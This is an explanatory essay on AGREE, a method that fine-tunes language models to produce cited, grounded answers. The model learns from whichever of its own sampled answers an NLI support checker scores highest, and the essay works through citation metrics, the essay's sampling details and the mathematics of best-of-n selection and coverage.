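# Training language models to give grounded answers using only queries: selecting and learning from the best-supported of several sampled responses

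## What a grounded answer is, and how support is measured

An answer from a language model is grounded when the source passages given to the model support the statements in it. Language models can write fluent sentences that have no support, a failure that researchers call hallucination. Citations do not prevent this, but they let a reader check each sentence against its source. A model can be trained to give grounded answers by showing it thousands of questions with well-cited answers, but such answers are scarce. *Effective Large Language Model Adaptation for Improved Grounding and Citation Generation* (Ye, Sun and colleagues, 2023) works around this shortage with a framework named AGREE. The model answers each question several times, a second model scores how well the passages support each answer, and training uses only the answer with the best score.

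One training question asks what kind of sentence contains an independent clause and a dependent clause. A search program, called the retriever, compares the question with a large collection of short passages, in this case from Wikipedia, and returns the closest matches. One passage, from an article on dependent clauses, defines a "complex sentence" as one with an independent clause and at least one dependent clause. Another, from an article on clause structure, explains that a dependent clause cannot stand alone, so a complex sentence also needs an independent one. The model receives the question and the passages together as input. The finished answer has two sentences, one for each of these points, and each ends with a citation, a marker pointing to the passage that supports it.

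A language model can give different answers to the same input, which makes it possible to choose the best-supported one. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next word and normally draws one at random according to those probabilities. Producing a whole answer this way is called sampling. A second sample for the grammar question might be as well supported as the first. A third might add that complex sentences are typical of legal prose, which may well be true, but neither passage mentions it.

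### Supported, true, used

Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, defined a test for support. A statement s is attributable to a set of passages P if an ordinary hearer would agree, at a chosen level of confidence, that "According to P, s". The statement must first make sense on its own. "He was 25 years old" can't be tested until someone specifies that "he" is George Harrison and that the time is the release of his album *Wonderwall Music*. A passage that gives Harrison's date of birth (25 February 1943) and the album's release date (November 1968) then supports the statement, even if it doesn't mention his age.

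So a source can support a claim without repeating it, and how far the claim can go beyond the source is partly a matter of judgement. A harder example from the same work lists the running times of three films (178, 179 and 201 minutes) next to the claim that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The sum is right, but a reader has to know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that all three figures refer to the cinema versions.

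The test doesn't measure whether P is correct. Rashkin and colleagues left the quality of the source to separate measures. *TRUE* (2022), a comparison of automatic checking methods by researchers at Tel Aviv University, Google and Meta, took the same approach because a verdict about the "real world" depends on the knowledge and beliefs of whoever gives it. Perhaps the better reason is practical, since a program can compare two texts but mostly can't find out what is true of the world.

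A grounded statement can therefore be false, and a true statement can be ungrounded. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a question-answering model built at DeepMind. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan as evidence. Human raters marked the answer as supported, although it is false. In the AGREE training data, an answer to the question "Could Robert Wadlow hypothetically see Frankenstein's monster's bald spot from above?" correctly states that Wadlow was 8 feet 11 inches tall. The answer depends on his height, but none of the retrieved passages mentions it, so the sentence counts as unsupported.

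Support can also be real and yet have had no part in producing the answer. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, use the question of what the capital of Germany is. A model can produce "Berlin" from what it absorbed in training and then attach a citation to a passage that happens to agree. Anyone who checks the citation will find it correct. For Wallat and colleagues a citation is faithful only if the cited passage was among those retrieved, supports the statement and also causally affected it. The third condition often fails: Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, put the share of unfaithful citations at roughly one in seven on Wikipedia-based questions. (The word "faithful" is a trap for anyone reading around in this field, since *TRUE* and many others use it for plain consistency with the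 source.)

*From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence* (2026), a study of memory in AI agents, points out that a grounded answer may be incomplete, leaving out items the question asked for, and that an answer that matches the reference answer may add unsupported claims.

### The support checker

A support checker is a model that takes a passage and a statement and outputs a number between 0 and 1, which estimates how likely it is that the passage supports the statement. Researchers have long trained models for this task under the name natural language inference (NLI), where the model decides whether one text (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or leaves it open. For grounding, the passage is the premise, the statement is the hypothesis, and the probability of entailment is the score. Reversing the two would test whether the statement entails the whole passage,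 which one short sentence almost never does.

*TRUE* compared twelve automatic methods on eleven datasets in which people had labelled texts as consistent or inconsistent with a source. The best single method on average was an NLI model with 11 billion parameters, built on Google's T5 and trained on the Adversarial NLI dataset. Given one consistent and one inconsistent text, it ranked the consistent one higher about 81.5% of the time, compared with about 63.8% for counting shared words and 50% for chance.

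The checker that later work calls TRUE is related to that model but is not the same one. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) describe the version they used in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, and AGREE uses a checker of the same name and size. It too has 11 billion parameters, but it was trained on six labelled datasets: SNLI and MNLI (general sentence pairs), SciTail (science questions), FEVER and VitaminC (claims set against Wikipedia evidence), and PAWS (pairs of sentences that share most of their words but may differ in meaning). The last three also supplied test material for the 2022 comparison, so the figure of 81.5 does not carry over to this version. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) still uses a T5 model of this size trained on the same six datasets, but only as a baseline, and warns that it may not represent NLI systems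 in general.

Methods for checking support are weak on small errors and long source texts. In one *TRUE* example, the source text explains that "philately" is the English version of a French word, but the generated sentence calls it a French word, and all of the best methods got the case wrong. Accuracy also fell once the source text passed about 200 words. This is a problem for answers with several citations, because the usual practice is to join the cited passages and check the sentence against all of them at once, and three 100-word passages already exceed that length.

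A newer option is to prompt a general-purpose language model to judge support. The prompt in *WinSyn* (2026), a pipeline for testing question answering in companies, instructs the judging model to break an answer into separate claims and label each as supported, partially supported or unsupported, with partially supported claims earning half a point. It also specifies that the score measures grounding in the retrieved evidence, not factual correctness, which is the same definition as in 2021.

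### Citation recall and citation precision

Gao and colleagues defined two scores from the checker's outputs, and researchers report them in most experiments on this training method. φ(P, s) is 1 if the checker classifies P as supporting s, and 0 if not.

An answer's citation recall is the average score of its sentences. A sentence scores 1 if it has at least one citation and its cited passages, joined together, support it, and 0 otherwise.

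Citation precision is scored for each citation and is meant to detect unnecessary ones. A citation c on a sentence s is irrelevant if φ(c, s) = 0, meaning the cited passage does not support the sentence by itself, and φ(the other cited passages, s) = 1, meaning the other passages support the sentence without it. A citation scores 1 if its sentence has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. The answer's citation precision is the average score over all its citations.

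Suppose a sampled answer to the grammar question has two sentences. The first defines a complex sentence and cites passage A, which supports the definition, and passage B, which does not. The second makes the remark about legal prose and cites passage C, which does not mention it.

- Recall: the first sentence gets 1, because A and B together support it. The second gets 0. The average is 1/2.
- Precision: the citation of A gets 1. The citation of B gets 0, because A is enough without it. The citation of C gets 0, because its sentence has no support. The average is 1/3.

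AGREE chooses among sampled answers using a grounding score, which is calculated in the same way as recall but with the checker's score between 0 and 1 in place of its yes-or-no verdict. Training therefore selects for nearly the same quantity that the evaluation measures, and the same checker computes both.

Gao and colleagues compared the automatic verdicts with human judgments on a sample of answers. The automatic verdicts matched the human ones 85.1% of the time for recall and 77.6% for precision. Agreement was lower for precision because the checker cannot detect partial support, so a passage that supports half of a sentence can count as irrelevant when other citations cover the whole sentence.

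Both scores ignore whether the answer is any good. Gao and colleagues tried handing in the first two sentences of the top search result as the answer, with a citation to itself. Citation recall came out at 98.7%, while the share of expected facts in the answer was less than half of what ChatGPT managed. Hence the need for a separate measure, answer correctness, which compares the response with a reference answer. In the method at issue here reference answers have this one use, in evaluation, and play no part in training. Five test sets come up again and again:

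| Test set | What it contains | Example | How correctness works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Questions that real users asked, with short factual answers | Where did the world's largest recorded wave occur? | The reference answer appears in the response |
| StrategyQA | Questions that need several unstated steps of reasoning | The one about Robert Wadlow | Share of right verdicts |
| ASQA | Ambiguous questions with more than one right answer | When did the US break away from England? | Share of the reference answers that appear |
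| QAMPARI | Questions whose answer is a list, 13 items on average | Which films have Gong Li in the cast? | Share of the list found; five items earn full marks |
| ELI5 | How and why questions from a Reddit forum, with long answers | How do student loans affect getting a mortgage? | Share of three claims from the reference answer that the response supports |

ASQA, QAMPARI and ELI5 make up ALCE, the benchmark that Gao and colleagues built around the two citation scores, with 1,000 questions from each.

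### Why cited answers are scarce

Many datasets pair questions with answers, but a dataset for training grounded answers would also need those answers to be in full sentences, with each sentence tied to a passage that supports it. Someone has to read the passages to write such answers, or at least to check them.

In 2022, Menick and colleagues found no existing dataset of sufficient quality. When they tried to build training targets from the evidence annotations in Natural Questions, the resulting models performed poorly and gave answers that were too similar. So they took only the questions from existing datasets, prompted their 280-billion-parameter model, Gopher, to produce tens of thousands of candidate answers with quotations, and paid people to pick out the good ones, which gave them about 5,000 training examples. They used a further 33,242 rated pairs of answers to train a reward model,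 which predicts which of two answers a human rater would prefer. In the final evaluation, raters found 80% of the answers both plausible and supported on a small subset of Natural Questions, and 67% on a small subset of ELI5. Much of this came from selecting among several answers. On the Natural Questions subset, the model after supervised training reached 50% with its first answer and 80% when the reward model picked the best of 64.

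A year later, Gao and colleagues used few-shot prompting instead of training. ALCE came with no training data because there were no suitable examples of citation to learn from, so they put two worked examples in the model's input. With this method, the ChatGPT of early 2023 reached a citation recall of 73.6% on ASQA, but only 51.1% on ELI5 and 20.5% on QAMPARI. LLaMA-13B, an open model of the time, reached 10.6% on ASQA. These models are long out of date, and their results matter only as a starting point for the training methods.

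Selection also raised ChatGPT's citation recall on ASQA, to 84.8%, when Gao and colleagues sampled four answers per question and kept the one with the highest recall. On the sample that human raters judged, recall rose by 4.6 points by their count and by 8.6 according to the checker, which is roughly what one would expect when the same checker both selects and scores the answers. On ELI5 the two counts were closer, at 8.9 and 10.2 points. Some of the gain is therefore an artefact of the checker, but the raters also found an improvement on both datasets.

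GopherCite's first training set consisted of the model's own answers to bare questions, selected by people. ALCE selected answers automatically but didn't train the model on them, so every new question still required generating and checking four answers. The natural next step is to have the checker select the answers and then train the model on them. People then only have to collect questions, not write or approve answers.

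## One round of training, step by step

A round of AGREE starts with a list of unlabelled queries, which are questions or claims without reference answers or marked evidence, and turns each one into a training example. Ye and colleagues ran this on two models from 2023: text-bison-001, which Google offered through an online interface, and Llama-2-13B, whose weights Meta had released. In the main experiments, each model learned from its own answers.

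### From a query to four answers

Ye and colleagues took the 4,500 queries from three existing datasets, with 2,500 from Natural Questions, 1,000 from StrategyQA and 1,000 from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. They wanted queries that required different kinds of reasoning, so they combined short factual questions, multi-step questions and claims to verify, such as "Ron Weasley is a President".

The retriever was GTR-large, a model with 335 million parameters. As Ni, Qu and colleagues explain in *Large Dual Encoders Are Generalizable Retrievers* (2021), it turns the query and each passage separately into a list of 768 numbers and ranks the passages by how similar their lists are to the query's, so a passage can match a query without sharing its words. The passages came from the 20 December 2018 snapshot of Wikipedia, the same one that Gao and colleagues split into 21 million 100-word pieces.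 The five best matches went into the language model's input.

Those five passages often lack a fact that the answer needs, and no later step in training supplies it. On ASQA's ambiguous questions, Gao and colleagues found that the top five passages contained only 56.8% of the reference answers.

The model then receives a zero-shot prompt, meaning instructions without worked examples. The prompt tells it to answer in three to five sentences, mention relevant details from the search results and ignore irrelevant ones, but doesn't mention citations. Ye and colleagues left out worked examples because the answers might imitate their style, and because the finished model would have to handle new queries without any. The prompt also allows the model to reuse the wording of the passages, so it can easily raise its grounding score by copying. This problem motivated *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026).

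The two models each answer every query four times, but they sample differently. Suppose a model gives four possible next words the probabilities 0.60, 0.30, 0.06 and 0.04.

- For text-bison, Ye and colleagues used a temperature of 0.5. This squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1, giving about 0.79, 0.20, 0.008 and 0.004. Likely words become likelier still.
- For Llama-2-13B they used nucleus sampling at 0.95. This keeps the smallest set of top words whose probabilities reach 0.95 in total (here the first three, with 0.96) and drops the rest. After rescaling, the three have about 0.63, 0.31 and 0.06.

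In this example, the third word has a real chance of being chosen under nucleus sampling but almost none at the lower temperature. Four answers sampled at a low temperature tend to be similar, so the selection step has less variety to choose from.

### Marking each sentence

The checker adds the citations afterwards. It scores each sentence against each of the five passages, and the highest score decides what happens:

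- Above 0.7, the sentence gets a citation to the passage with that score.
- If no passage scores above 0.5, the sentence goes on a list of unsupported statements.
- In between, the sentence gets neither mark.

The checker's verdict changes from "not supported" to "supported" at a score of 0.5. Ye and colleagues require a higher score for a citation, to make the citations more precise. Both thresholds appear in the appendix of their paper. The main text describes a simpler rule with a single threshold, under which every sentence without a citation counts as unsupported.

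All this takes a lot of computing but no human labour. Checking four answers of four sentences each against five passages takes 80 checks per query, or 360,000 for the whole list. The checker has 11 billion parameters, nearly as many as the 13-billion-parameter Llama model that learns from it. The weight files for the checker's published version, Google's *t5_xxl_true_nli_mixture*, total about 45 gigabytes.

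Under this rule, each sentence gets at most one citation. The checker therefore reads one short passage at a time, which helps because such models do worse on long texts made by joining passages. But a sentence that needs two passages tends to get no credit. If George Harrison's date of birth and the release date of his album were in different passages, a correct checker would mark the statement of his age as unsupported. As a result, the training examples contain no sentence that combines two sources and cites both.

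### Choosing one answer

For an answer with sentences s₁ to sₙ, where Eᵢ is the passage cited for sentence sᵢ, the grounding score is

G = (1/n) × [φ(E₁, s₁) + … + φ(Eₙ, sₙ)]

Here φ is the checker's score, between 0 and 1. Ye and colleagues don't define φ for a sentence with no cited passage. The natural choice is zero, as in Gao and colleagues' citation recall. In a summary for Google's research blog, *Effective large language model adaptation for improved grounding*, Ye and Sun (2024) describe the response's score as an average over all its sentences, so the uncited ones at least count towards n.

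The table works through four invented answers to one query, with zero for every uncited sentence.

| Answer | Best checker score for each sentence | Sum over cited sentences | Grounding score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 / 5 = 0.72 |
| B | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 2.7 | 2.7 / 3 = 0.90 |
| C | 0.95, 0.60, 0.85 | 1.8 | 1.8 / 3 = 0.60 |
| D | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 | 2.7 | 2.7 / 4 = 0.675 |

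AGREE keeps the answer with the highest score, an operation that mathematicians write as argmax. B wins and the other three go to waste.

A reader might well prefer A, because it makes four supported statements and B makes only three. A loses because of its fifth sentence, without which it would also score 0.90 and tie with B. Adding a sentence raises the average only if the new sentence scores above the current average. If B had a fourth sentence scoring 0.85, that sentence would have a citation and give the reader more information, but it would lower B's score from 0.90 to about 0.89. The rule therefore gives short answers an advantage.

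The citation threshold can change how the responses rank. C's middle sentence is more likely supported than not, with a checker score of 0.60, but it falls below the threshold of 0.7 and so adds nothing to C's score. If uncited sentences kept their raw scores, C would score 0.80 and move from last place to second, ahead of A at 0.76 and D at 0.75. B would win either way, but if the scores were closer, the treatment of uncited sentences could change the winner.

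### What the model learns to write

Ye and colleagues then turn the chosen answer into text that the model can learn to produce. They write the citations as passage numbers in square brackets before the full stop. Below the answer, they add the heading "Sentences Not Supported by Citations", followed by the sentences on the unsupported list, or the word "None" if the list is empty.

The training prompt repeats the instructions used for sampling, but also tells the model to cite the search results by number and then review its response to find the unsupported sentences. The original answer was sampled without citations, and a separate checker added them and identified the unsupported sentences. The fine-tuned model has to produce the answer, the citations and the list of unsupported sentences in a single output.

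Both sentences in the grammar example have citations, so the list is "None". The prompt required three to five sentences, but answers are selected only for their support, so an answer isn't penalised for being too short.

The Robert Wadlow question shows what happens when retrieval goes badly. The five passages concern Frankenstein's monster in various films, a comic-book character who is 5 feet 6 inches tall, the actor Glenn Strange, the actor John Bloom, and plastic model figures. None of them, as Ye and colleagues print them, mentions Wadlow. The answer that became the training example has four sentences:

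| Sentence (abridged) | Mark |
|---|---|
| Yes, Wadlow could see the monster's bald spot from above | None |
| The monster has a square bald head | Cites the passage on Frankenstein's monster |
| Wadlow was 8 feet 11 inches tall | Listed as unsupported |
| John Bloom, who was 7 feet 4 inches tall, played the monster | Cites the passage on Bloom |

The first sentence answers the question, but it has no citation and isn't on the list. If Ye and colleagues applied their thresholds as written, its best score must have fallen between 0.5 and 0.7. The checker would then have rated a sentence about Wadlow as more likely than not to be supported by a passage that doesn't mention him. Perhaps the passage's mentions of bald heads and tall actors raised the score. Under the single threshold in the main text, the sentence would have gone on the list, where it belongs because no citation supports it.

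Two of the four sentences have citations, each with a score between 0.7 and 1, so the grounding score is between 0.35 and 0.5 if uncited sentences count as zero. This answer was still selected, so the other three samples scored no higher. An answer that began with "No" and received the same marks would have had the same grounding score, so selecting by this score can't distinguish a right verdict from a wrong one for this query.

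Ye and colleagues deliberately kept unsupported sentences in the training data because they didn't want to force every answer to be perfectly grounded. A model can answer more flexibly if it may draw on its own knowledge, provided it flags what the passages don't support. The flagged sentences can also guide a further search when the model is in use. However, this training also teaches the model to write unsupported sentences. Wadlow's height appears in both the answer and the list of unsupported sentences, and the model learns to produce it in both places.

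### Fine-tuning

The rest of the procedure is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The model sees the query, the passages and the instructions, and training adjusts its weights to raise the probability of each word of the target text. This is self-distillation, because the model learns to give in one attempt the kind of answer it previously gave only as the best of four. The target text includes the checker's marks, so the model also learns to imitate the checker. It would learn some of this even if the target were a randomly chosen one of the four answers, marked by the checker.

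The 4,500 queries yield 18,000 sampled answers, of which 4,500 remain after selection. Ye and colleagues set aside 10% of these examples as development data for choosing settings, which leaves about 4,050 for training. The development examples come from the same procedure, so choosing the settings needs no reference answers either.

They used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a cheap way of fine-tuning a large model. A language model consists mostly of large tables of numbers called weight matrices. LoRA leaves each original matrix W unchanged and learns a correction to it, which is the product of two much thinner matrices:

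W′ = W + BA

For a matrix with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, full fine-tuning would adjust 25 million numbers. With a rank of 32, the value used for Llama, B has 32 columns and A has 32 rows, so training adjusts 320,000 numbers, or about 1.3%. Llama's training covered the examples four times, at a learning rate of 0.00001, on two A100 graphics processors. For text-bison, Ye and colleagues used Google's tuning service with its default settings, except that they set the number of training steps to 1,000 after also trying 500 and 2,000.

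### The stated goal and the actual one

Ye and colleagues describe the aim of the training with one formula and carry it out with another. The first asks for answers that are well grounded but otherwise close to what the original model would have written. Without reference answers there is nothing else to hold the content in place, so they take the original model's own output as the standard. In their notation M_B is the base model, meaning the model before this training, and M_A is the adapted model after it. For a query Q and a collection of passages D, the stated goal is to maximise the average value of

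M_B(A | Q, D) × 1{G(A, C) ≥ τ}

over answers A with citations C that the adapted model produces. The second factor is 1 if the grounding score reaches a threshold τ and 0 if it doesn't. An answer below the threshold is worth nothing. An answer above it is worth the probability that the base model would have given it, and any further gain in grounding is irrelevant.

What the training maximises instead is

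the sum over all queries of log M(T | Q, D)

where M is the model in training and T is the target text for the query, consisting of the selected answer, its citations and the list of unsupported sentences. Ye and colleagues argue that this serves the same purpose, because the selected answer came from the base model and so can't be far from what that model would write. That is a reasonable argument, and it holds for the wording of the sentences. (The citations and the list are new, as they have to be.) But the two formulas differ in several ways that affect what the model learns.

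Ye and colleagues never give the threshold τ a value, because nothing in the procedure uses one. The argmax always returns an answer, so every query produces a training example, however poor its best answer. With a threshold of 0.7, the Wadlow answer would have counted for nothing under the stated goal, but it still became a training example. Even a query whose four answers all scored zero would leave four tied candidates, and Ye and colleagues describe no rule for discarding them. *Learning to generate answers with citations via factual consistency models* (2024) describes another method, which alternates between generating cited texts and fine-tuning on those that pass a checker's filter. That filter can reject everything generated for a query.

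AGREE's choice can also differ from the stated goal among answers above the threshold. With τ at 0.7, two of the four invented answers pass, A at 0.72 and B at 0.90. Under the stated goal, the better of the two is the one with the higher probability under the base model. Even if that is A, AGREE picks B because its grounding score is higher. The base model's probability affects which answers are sampled, but not which of the four is chosen. AGREE therefore rewards grounding beyond the level the stated goal requires.

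The stated goal might also have put longer answers at a disadvantage. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its words, so it tends to shrink as the text grows, and B might well have been more probable than A. Neither formula includes a term for how informative an answer is.

The last difference is that the stated goal has the checker score the adapted model's answers, while in the actual training it scores only the base model's answers, before fine-tuning begins. If the adapted model starts to attach citations to the wrong passages, the errors show up only in the evaluation afterwards, because the checker doesn't compute a grounding score for the new answers during training.

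### The supervision behind "queries alone"

Ye and colleagues write that their method needs only unlabelled queries and an NLI model. This is accurate for the new training data, but a good deal of human judgement has already gone into the method's components, including the NLI model used as the checker.

People labelled the material that the checker learned from. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) describes 185,445 claims made by altering sentences from Wikipedia. Annotators who hadn't seen the original sentence classed each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information, and for the first two classes they recorded the sentences they used as evidence. Their agreement was 0.68 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, so the labels are partly a matter of opinion. *TRUE* describes how two of the other datasets were made. For VitaminC, annotators compared Wikipedia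 sentences before and after a factual revision and wrote one claim that only the old version supported and one that only the new version did. For PAWS, a program swapped words or translated sentences into another language and back, and human raters judged whether the meaning had changed.

AGREE takes 1,000 of its queries from FEVER without their labels, but the checker that scores the answers to them was trained partly on FEVER with its labels. The labels therefore affect the language model only indirectly, through the checker's scores. The checker may well be more reliable on these queries than on questions from a field that its training data didn't cover.

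The retriever, GTR, has a similar history. Ni and colleagues first trained it on 2 billion pairs of questions and answers from websites such as Reddit and Stack Overflow, then fine-tuned it on MS MARCO, a dataset of 532,000 pairs of search queries and matching documents. Their paper is inconsistent about whether they also used 130,000 pairs from Natural Questions, in which people had matched a question to a passage. One part lists these pairs in the default training data, while others describe the finished models as if only MS MARCO had been used for fine-tuning. If the pairs were used, GTR had already been trained on the dataset that provides more than half of AGREE's queries.

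The corpus and the queries also fit each other unusually well. Wikipedia is an edited reference work, and the FEVER claims began as sentences from it. *Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?* (2021), which introduced StrategyQA, requires every question to have a definite answer that someone can reach from a given corpus. So although the queries come without labels, people have already ensured that many of them can be answered from the source. A company that collects questions from its customers can't assume this, and its documents may lack answers to half of them.

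The method also starts from a model that can already follow instructions. Google Cloud's documentation page *Class PaLM2TextGenerator (1.17.0)* describes text-bison as fine-tuned to follow natural-language instructions. For Llama, Ye and colleagues used the chat version because it did better than the raw model in early tests. According to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta had fine-tuned its chat models on 27,540 prompts with good answers. It also trained reward models on 1,418,091 comparisons in which people chose the better of two responses. The largest chat model, with 70 billion parameters, generated several answers to each prompt, a reward model picked the best, and Meta fine-tuned the smaller models on those answers. Llama-2-13B had therefore already been trained on answers chosen by best-of-n selection, using a reward model trained on human preferences, before AGREE began.

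Someone who wants to train another English-language model on Wikipedia can download and reuse the checker and the retriever, and needs to collect only queries. Moving to another language is harder because this checker is built for English, and Ye and colleagues leave other languages to future work. Without a checker that works in the new language, the method can't select the best-supported response, however many queries are available.

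## What choosing the best of n samples can teach a model

In AGREE, the language model learns only from answers it could already give. How much the model can improve depends on how much better the best of four samples is than a single sample, and on how often four samples include a good answer. Both questions have fairly simple mathematical answers.

### The best-of-n distribution

Best-of-n selection means sampling n answers to a query and keeping the one with the highest score. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) derives the probability that a given answer is selected.

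Rank every answer the model could give to the query by its score, and assume that no two scores are equal. Let F(y) be the probability that a single sample scores no higher than answer y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores lower than y. The best of n samples scores no higher than y only if all n do, which happens with probability F(y)ⁿ. All n score lower than y with probability F⁻(y)ⁿ. The difference is the probability that the winner is y itself:

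πₙ(y) = F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ

With n = 4, the selected response comes from the lower half of the ranking only about 6% of the time (0.5⁴) and from the top tenth about 34% of the time (1 − 0.9⁴). Selection makes no answer more than n times as likely, so an answer that the model gives once in a thousand attempts is selected at most four times in a thousand.

The win rate is the probability that the answer selected from n samples scores higher than one additional sample. Each of the n + 1 samples is equally likely to have the highest score, and the selected answer loses only if the additional sample has it. The win rate is therefore n/(n + 1), or 80% for n = 4.

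A second formula measures how far selection moves the answers away from the base model. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(πₙ(y)/π(y)) over the winning answers, where π is the base model's distribution. Suppose there are very many possible answers, each of them improbable, and let u be an answer's position in the ranking, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. For a single sample, every value of u is equally likely. For the winner of n, the density at u is n·uⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is then the average of log n + (n − 1) log u over the winners, and since log u averages −1/n, the result is

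log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 4 this is 1.386 − 0.75, or about 0.64 nats (the unit of information based on natural logarithms). Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula, which researchers had used for years as the exact divergence, is only an upper bound. Newer work such as *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) uses it as a bound.

Ties lower both the win rate and the divergence. In an example from Beirami and colleagues, a model has two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. With n = 4, the better output wins unless all four samples are the worse one, so its probability rises to 15/16. The divergence is then about 0.46 nats, and it cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69, for any n. If a tie counts as half a win, the win rate is about 72%. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) shows in a related setting, with answers drawn from a fixed pool, that the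 winner's average rank is exactly n/(n + 1) without ties and that ties can only reduce it. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) gives the general correction. If a group of answers shares one score, selection multiplies the probability of each by (Fⁿ − (F⁻)ⁿ)/(F − F⁻), where F is the probability that a sample scores at or below that score and F⁻ is the probability that it scores strictly below. For a top group that makes up 40% of the samples, the factor at n = 4 is about 2.2 instead of nearly 4.

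Exact ties should be uncommon in AGREE because the checker's scores are decimals. They occur when the model writes the same answer twice, or when several answers have no citations and all score zero. Near-ties are probably a bigger problem, because an answer that scores 0.91 beats one that scores 0.90 even if a reader would find them equally well supported. The 80% figure is based on the checker's scores, so it may overstate the gain in real support.

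*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) analyzes how much harm a faulty scorer can do. Suppose the scorer ranks 5% of random pairs of answers the wrong way round. Selection makes any answer at most n times as likely, so it can multiply this error by at most n. With n = 4, the winner still has better true support than a single sample at least 60% of the time (80% with a perfect scorer, minus 20%). With n = 16, the guarantee falls to 14% (94% minus 80%), which is too low to be useful. These are worst-case figures, but they show why a larger n can do harm. Sriraman and Block prove that when n is well chosen, no other method using only samples and scores has a much better worst case.

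### The coverage limit

Selection can't pick an answer that the model didn't produce. Suppose that a fraction p of the model's possible answers to a query is well grounded, weighted by how often it gives them. One sample misses with probability 1 − p, and all n miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one well-grounded answer is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each sample has a 40% chance of being well grounded, four samples include a well-grounded answer 87% of the time. The pass rate in START, another method that trains a model on its own cited answers, was 3.24%. At that rate, four samples include a well-grounded answer only 12% of the time.

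| Samples (n) | Win rate without ties | Bound on divergence (nats) | Chance of a good answer, p = 0.4 | Chance of a good answer, p = 0.0324 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 40% | 3% |
| 2 | 67% | 0.19 | 64% | 6% |
| 4 | 80% | 0.64 | 87% | 12% |
| 16 | 94% | 1.84 | over 99% | 41% |
| 64 | 98% | 3.17 | over 99% | 88% |

The win rate doesn't depend on p. At p = 0.0324, the best of four still has an 80% win rate by score, but usually all four answers are poorly grounded.

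The formula applies to one query at a time, so using an average p over many queries can mislead. If p is 0.8 for half the queries and 0 for the rest, the average is still 0.4, but four samples include a good answer for only about 50% of the queries. Bad retrieval produces this kind of split. A low sampling temperature tends to widen it, because it concentrates each query's samples on the model's most likely answer, good or bad.

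Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, put the coverage limit into a general theory of how a model can improve by training on its own output. Such training can't create information that the model lacks, but it can make good answers easier to reach, because models are often better at recognising a good answer than at producing one. In this process, which they call "sharpening", the model scores its own samples, for example by how probable it finds each whole answer, and learns to give the high-scoring ones more often. They define a coverage coefficient as the average over queries of 1 divided by the probability that the base model gives its best answer. If that probability is 1/100 for every query, the coefficient is 100. In the worst case, any method that only samples and scores needs a total number of samples that grows at least in proportion to this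 coefficient.

Huang and colleagues also tested the idea on small models of the time, sampling 50 responses per question and training on the most probable one. On a set of hard mathematics problems, Phi-3.5-Mini's accuracy rose by about 19% compared with the original model choosing the likeliest word at each step. On easier problems it rose by about 2%. These figures somewhat overstate the method's benefit, because they come from cases where selection without training had already worked well, and from the best point in each training run. In some other cases accuracy fell as the number of samples grew, partly because short answers have higher probability, so selection favoured answers that skipped the reasoning. AGREE's grounding score also favours short answers, but for a different reason.

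AGREE uses a separate checker to score the answers, so it isn't sharpening in the strict sense. Because the checker was trained on human labels, its scores can add information that the language model couldn't supply itself, but it can only score the four answers that the model sampled.

### Selecting at every query, or once in training

The simplest way to use best-of-n selection is at inference, when the model is in use. At n = 4, a service with a million queries would generate and check four million answers. Self-distillation needs several answers per query only during training.

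The saving has a price. As *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) explains, one round of distillation makes the model at most as good as best-of-n selection from the base model. Selection at inference also judges the actual answer that the user will receive, whereas the distilled model has to manage without the checker. (Someone who can afford several samples at inference might train the model differently. It then needs only one good answer among the n, and the others can be as varied as they like.)

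If fine-tuning used a random sample from the model instead of the best of four, the model would on average learn nothing about wording, since it would only be imitating what it already does. But AGREE samples at a low temperature or drops the least likely words, so even a random choice would strengthen the model's preference for its likelier words. Selecting the best of four adds at most 0.64 nats (about 0.92 bits) per query, slightly less information than the answer to one yes-or-no question can provide. No single example can teach the model much, so what it applies to new queries has to come from tendencies that thousands of selected answers share.

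Those tendencies can carry over to new passages. If the selected answers more often keep to the passages and leave out asides like the remark about legal prose, the model can learn to do the same. It can just as easily learn brevity or copying, if the selected answers were more often short or copied. The particular facts in the training answers are mostly useless for other queries. Robert Wadlow's height, for example, doesn't help with a question about student loans. The model's one answer to a new query may also still be one that would have ranked last among four samples.

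Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, sought to imitate the best-of-n distribution more closely. Fine-tuning on selected answers, as AGREE does, minimises the forward KL divergence, which penalises the model for giving low probability to answers that best-of-n selection would choose. This tends to spread the model's probability widely, including over answers that selection would reject. The backward KL divergence instead penalises the model for producing answers that selection would rarely choose. Computing it requires sampling from the model during training and scoring the new answers, which AGREE never does.

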